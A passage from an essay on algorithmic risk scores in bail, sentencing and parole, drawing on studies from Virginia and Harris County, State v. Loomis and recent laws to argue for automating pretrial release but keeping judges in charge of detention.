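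In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that offenders just on the low-risk side of the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just on the other side, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of the people the guidelines recommended for an alternative to prison or jail got one. Judges were often lenient with young offenders in particular. Youth raises the risk score because it is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame.

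After judges began using the score, the chance of imprisonment for young offenders rose by four percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15. Many of their lenient decisions towards young offenders are better understood as judgements about blame, which the score wasn't designed to measure, though a researcher who looked only at reoffending would count them as mistakes. Following the score strictly would also have had benefits, chiefly less imprisonment overall, but with what *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes as "a small increase in recidivism", or reoffending.

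However, in the courts where the score had the most influence, judges were more likely to use their discretion to show leniency to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. The chance of mercy may be a good reason to keep a human decider, but someone has to check which defendants receive it.

**Inconsistency.** *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The researchers fitted a short set of yes-or-no rules to each magistrate's decisions, using facts such as age and pending cases. For 17 magistrates, the rules reproduced at least 85% of decisions, excluding those that no good set of rules could explain. But each magistrate seemed to follow different rules. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached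 the same result 76% of the time, and two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time.

This weakens the argument that a human judge gives each defendant individual attention. Many defendants in Houston already face something like an algorithm, but it is unpublished and depends on which judge is sitting that day.

The unexplained decisions are the best evidence for keeping people involved. They made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. Manchanda and colleagues read the records for a sample of these decisions, and every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail of the case that the database lacked. They conclude that defendants always need recourse to a human, even if a short formula could reproduce most decisions.

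### What the law reserves for judges

The leading American case on sentencing scores is *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to offences connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge saw his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose supplier warned against using it for sentencing, and gave him a sentence in the maximum range. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine the tool's secret formula. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep consulting such scores if they came with written warnings about their limits. But it barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe.

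Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, think the court failed to answer Loomis's real complaint. He may well have received the same sentence without the score, and he is white, so a bias against Black defendants wouldn't have hurt him. They argue that the court still wronged him, because a person facing prison should be able to understand how the state assessed him and use that to argue his case. A published points system like the PSA would largely have solved this problem, whereas a more accurate secret formula would not.

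The ban on determinative scores is also hard to enforce. In Virginia, a single point on the score apparently decided whether about six in every 100 offenders near the cut-off were locked up, though no judge would have said so. The effect is visible only across thousands of cases, so an individual offender could never prove it on appeal. To enforce the rule in *Loomis*, a court would need to publish such statistics regularly.

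The EU's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It still allows software to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The ban applies even to accurate systems, because its purpose is to have the state judge people by what they have done. How the ban applies to pretrial scores is somewhat unclear, because they start from an arrest and a criminal record but also count age, which nobody is responsible for. A score that informs a judge is probably lawful, though classed as high-risk, while a system that jailed people on the score alone would be much closer to what the ban prohibits.

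Other recent laws reserve the decision itself for a human official. Under Italy's Law 132 of 2025, magistrates must make every decision about interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting judicial measures. A Virginia act of the same year requires the responsible official to make decisions such as those on pretrial release, sentencing and parole, and lets people challenge an AI tool's recommendation as far as the law otherwise permits.

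These laws protect the norm about authority, and they will still make sense when software predicts better than it does now. But they can't ensure that the judge thinks independently, and they apply to lenient decisions as well as harsh ones. Virginia's act would stop a computer from jailing someone and from releasing a low-risk defendant at 2 a.m. when no judge is available.

### Should release and detention be automated differently?

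If a city showed that its pretrial score was more accurate than its judges, that would be a good reason to release low-scoring defendants automatically, but not to detain high-scoring ones automatically.

Part of the reason is that "high risk" usually means a much lower chance of misconduct than it suggests. In the mid-Atlantic city, roughly 16% of released defendants missed court or were arrested again. The rate for high-risk people whom judges released anyway was 14.8 percentage points higher than for low-risk people, or about 30%. Those whom judges kept in jail may have been riskier. But at 30%, automatic detention would jail seven people who would have done neither for every three who would have missed court or been arrested again. To justify that, the benefit of preventing one person's misconduct would have to outweigh the harm of wrongly jailing 2.3 people. It could if the misconduct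 were a serious assault, but hardly if it were a missed court date.

The two policies also differ in whether a city can discover the software's mistakes. If the software releases people who turn out to be dangerous, new arrests reveal the error and officials can lower the cut-off, but if it detains people who would have been harmless, nothing reveals the error. An algorithm that was accurate when tested could therefore become badly wrong over ten years while its detention decisions still appeared to be working.

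Judges' own incentives are another reason to automate release but not detention. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. Automatic release removes that pressure in the easy cases, while automatic detention would add to it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct. These judges seem to have followed the recommendations mainly to protect themselves.

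Finally, the norms for releasing people differ from those for jailing them. Few people think that only a judge may let someone go. Police officers do it whenever they issue a citation instead of making an arrest, and the 2011 Kentucky law required them to do so for many misdemeanours. But before someone is jailed without a conviction, people expect a judge to hear the defendant and give reasons. The defendant still has a claim to be heard even when the forecast is accurate.

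Harris County has tried something close to automatic release, using a fixed rule about charges instead of a score. Under a 2019 court settlement, most people accused of misdemeanours are released without cash bail, and magistrates hold hearings only for more serious cases. In 2015, more than 60% of people arrested for misdemeanours stayed in jail until their case ended. The figure is now about 10%, according to the Wilson Center's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety*. Other things changed in those years, so the rule may not explain all of the improvement in safety, but the county evidently didn't need a judge's prediction for each person it released.

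Judges in the mid-Atlantic city detained about 3,800 defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. If these people had behaved like other low-risk defendants, fewer than 600 would have missed court or been arrested again. Some were probably riskier than their scores indicated, for example because the judge knew of a threat to a witness. The best design is therefore level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless a human objects in time. Software would order release after, say, six hours, unless a prosecutor stated a specific reason to send the case to a judge. Level 6 is usually a bad choice for pivotal decisions, but here the default outcome does the defendant no harm.

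Automatic release could still harm someone other than the defendant. A man accused of beating his partner may have no record and a low risk score, yet his release could put her in danger within hours. Legislators should exclude such charges from automatic release openly, in the statute, instead of adjusting the algorithm's weights.

A judge should decide on detention after a hearing, at level 1 or 2, with the score available as a forecast but no recommendation. A low score could still limit the judge's power. For example, the judge could be required to give written reasons before detaining anyone below the cut-off. Leaving the decision to judges would lose some accuracy, since most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm. But much of the gain from better prediction comes from not jailing low-risk people, which automatic release would already achieve.

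Judges may treat everyone the software didn't release as dangerous. The court should therefore track how often judges detain people just above the cut-off, and compare this with the rate before the change.

The same distinction works for parole, where a court has already set the punishment and the board mostly has to predict whether the prisoner will reoffend. Software could release low-risk prisoners on the earliest date the sentence allows, while anyone facing refusal would get a hearing. The distinction works less well for sentencing, because a light sentence also expresses a judgement about how wrong the offence was, and the victim and the public have as much interest as the offender in who makes that judgement.
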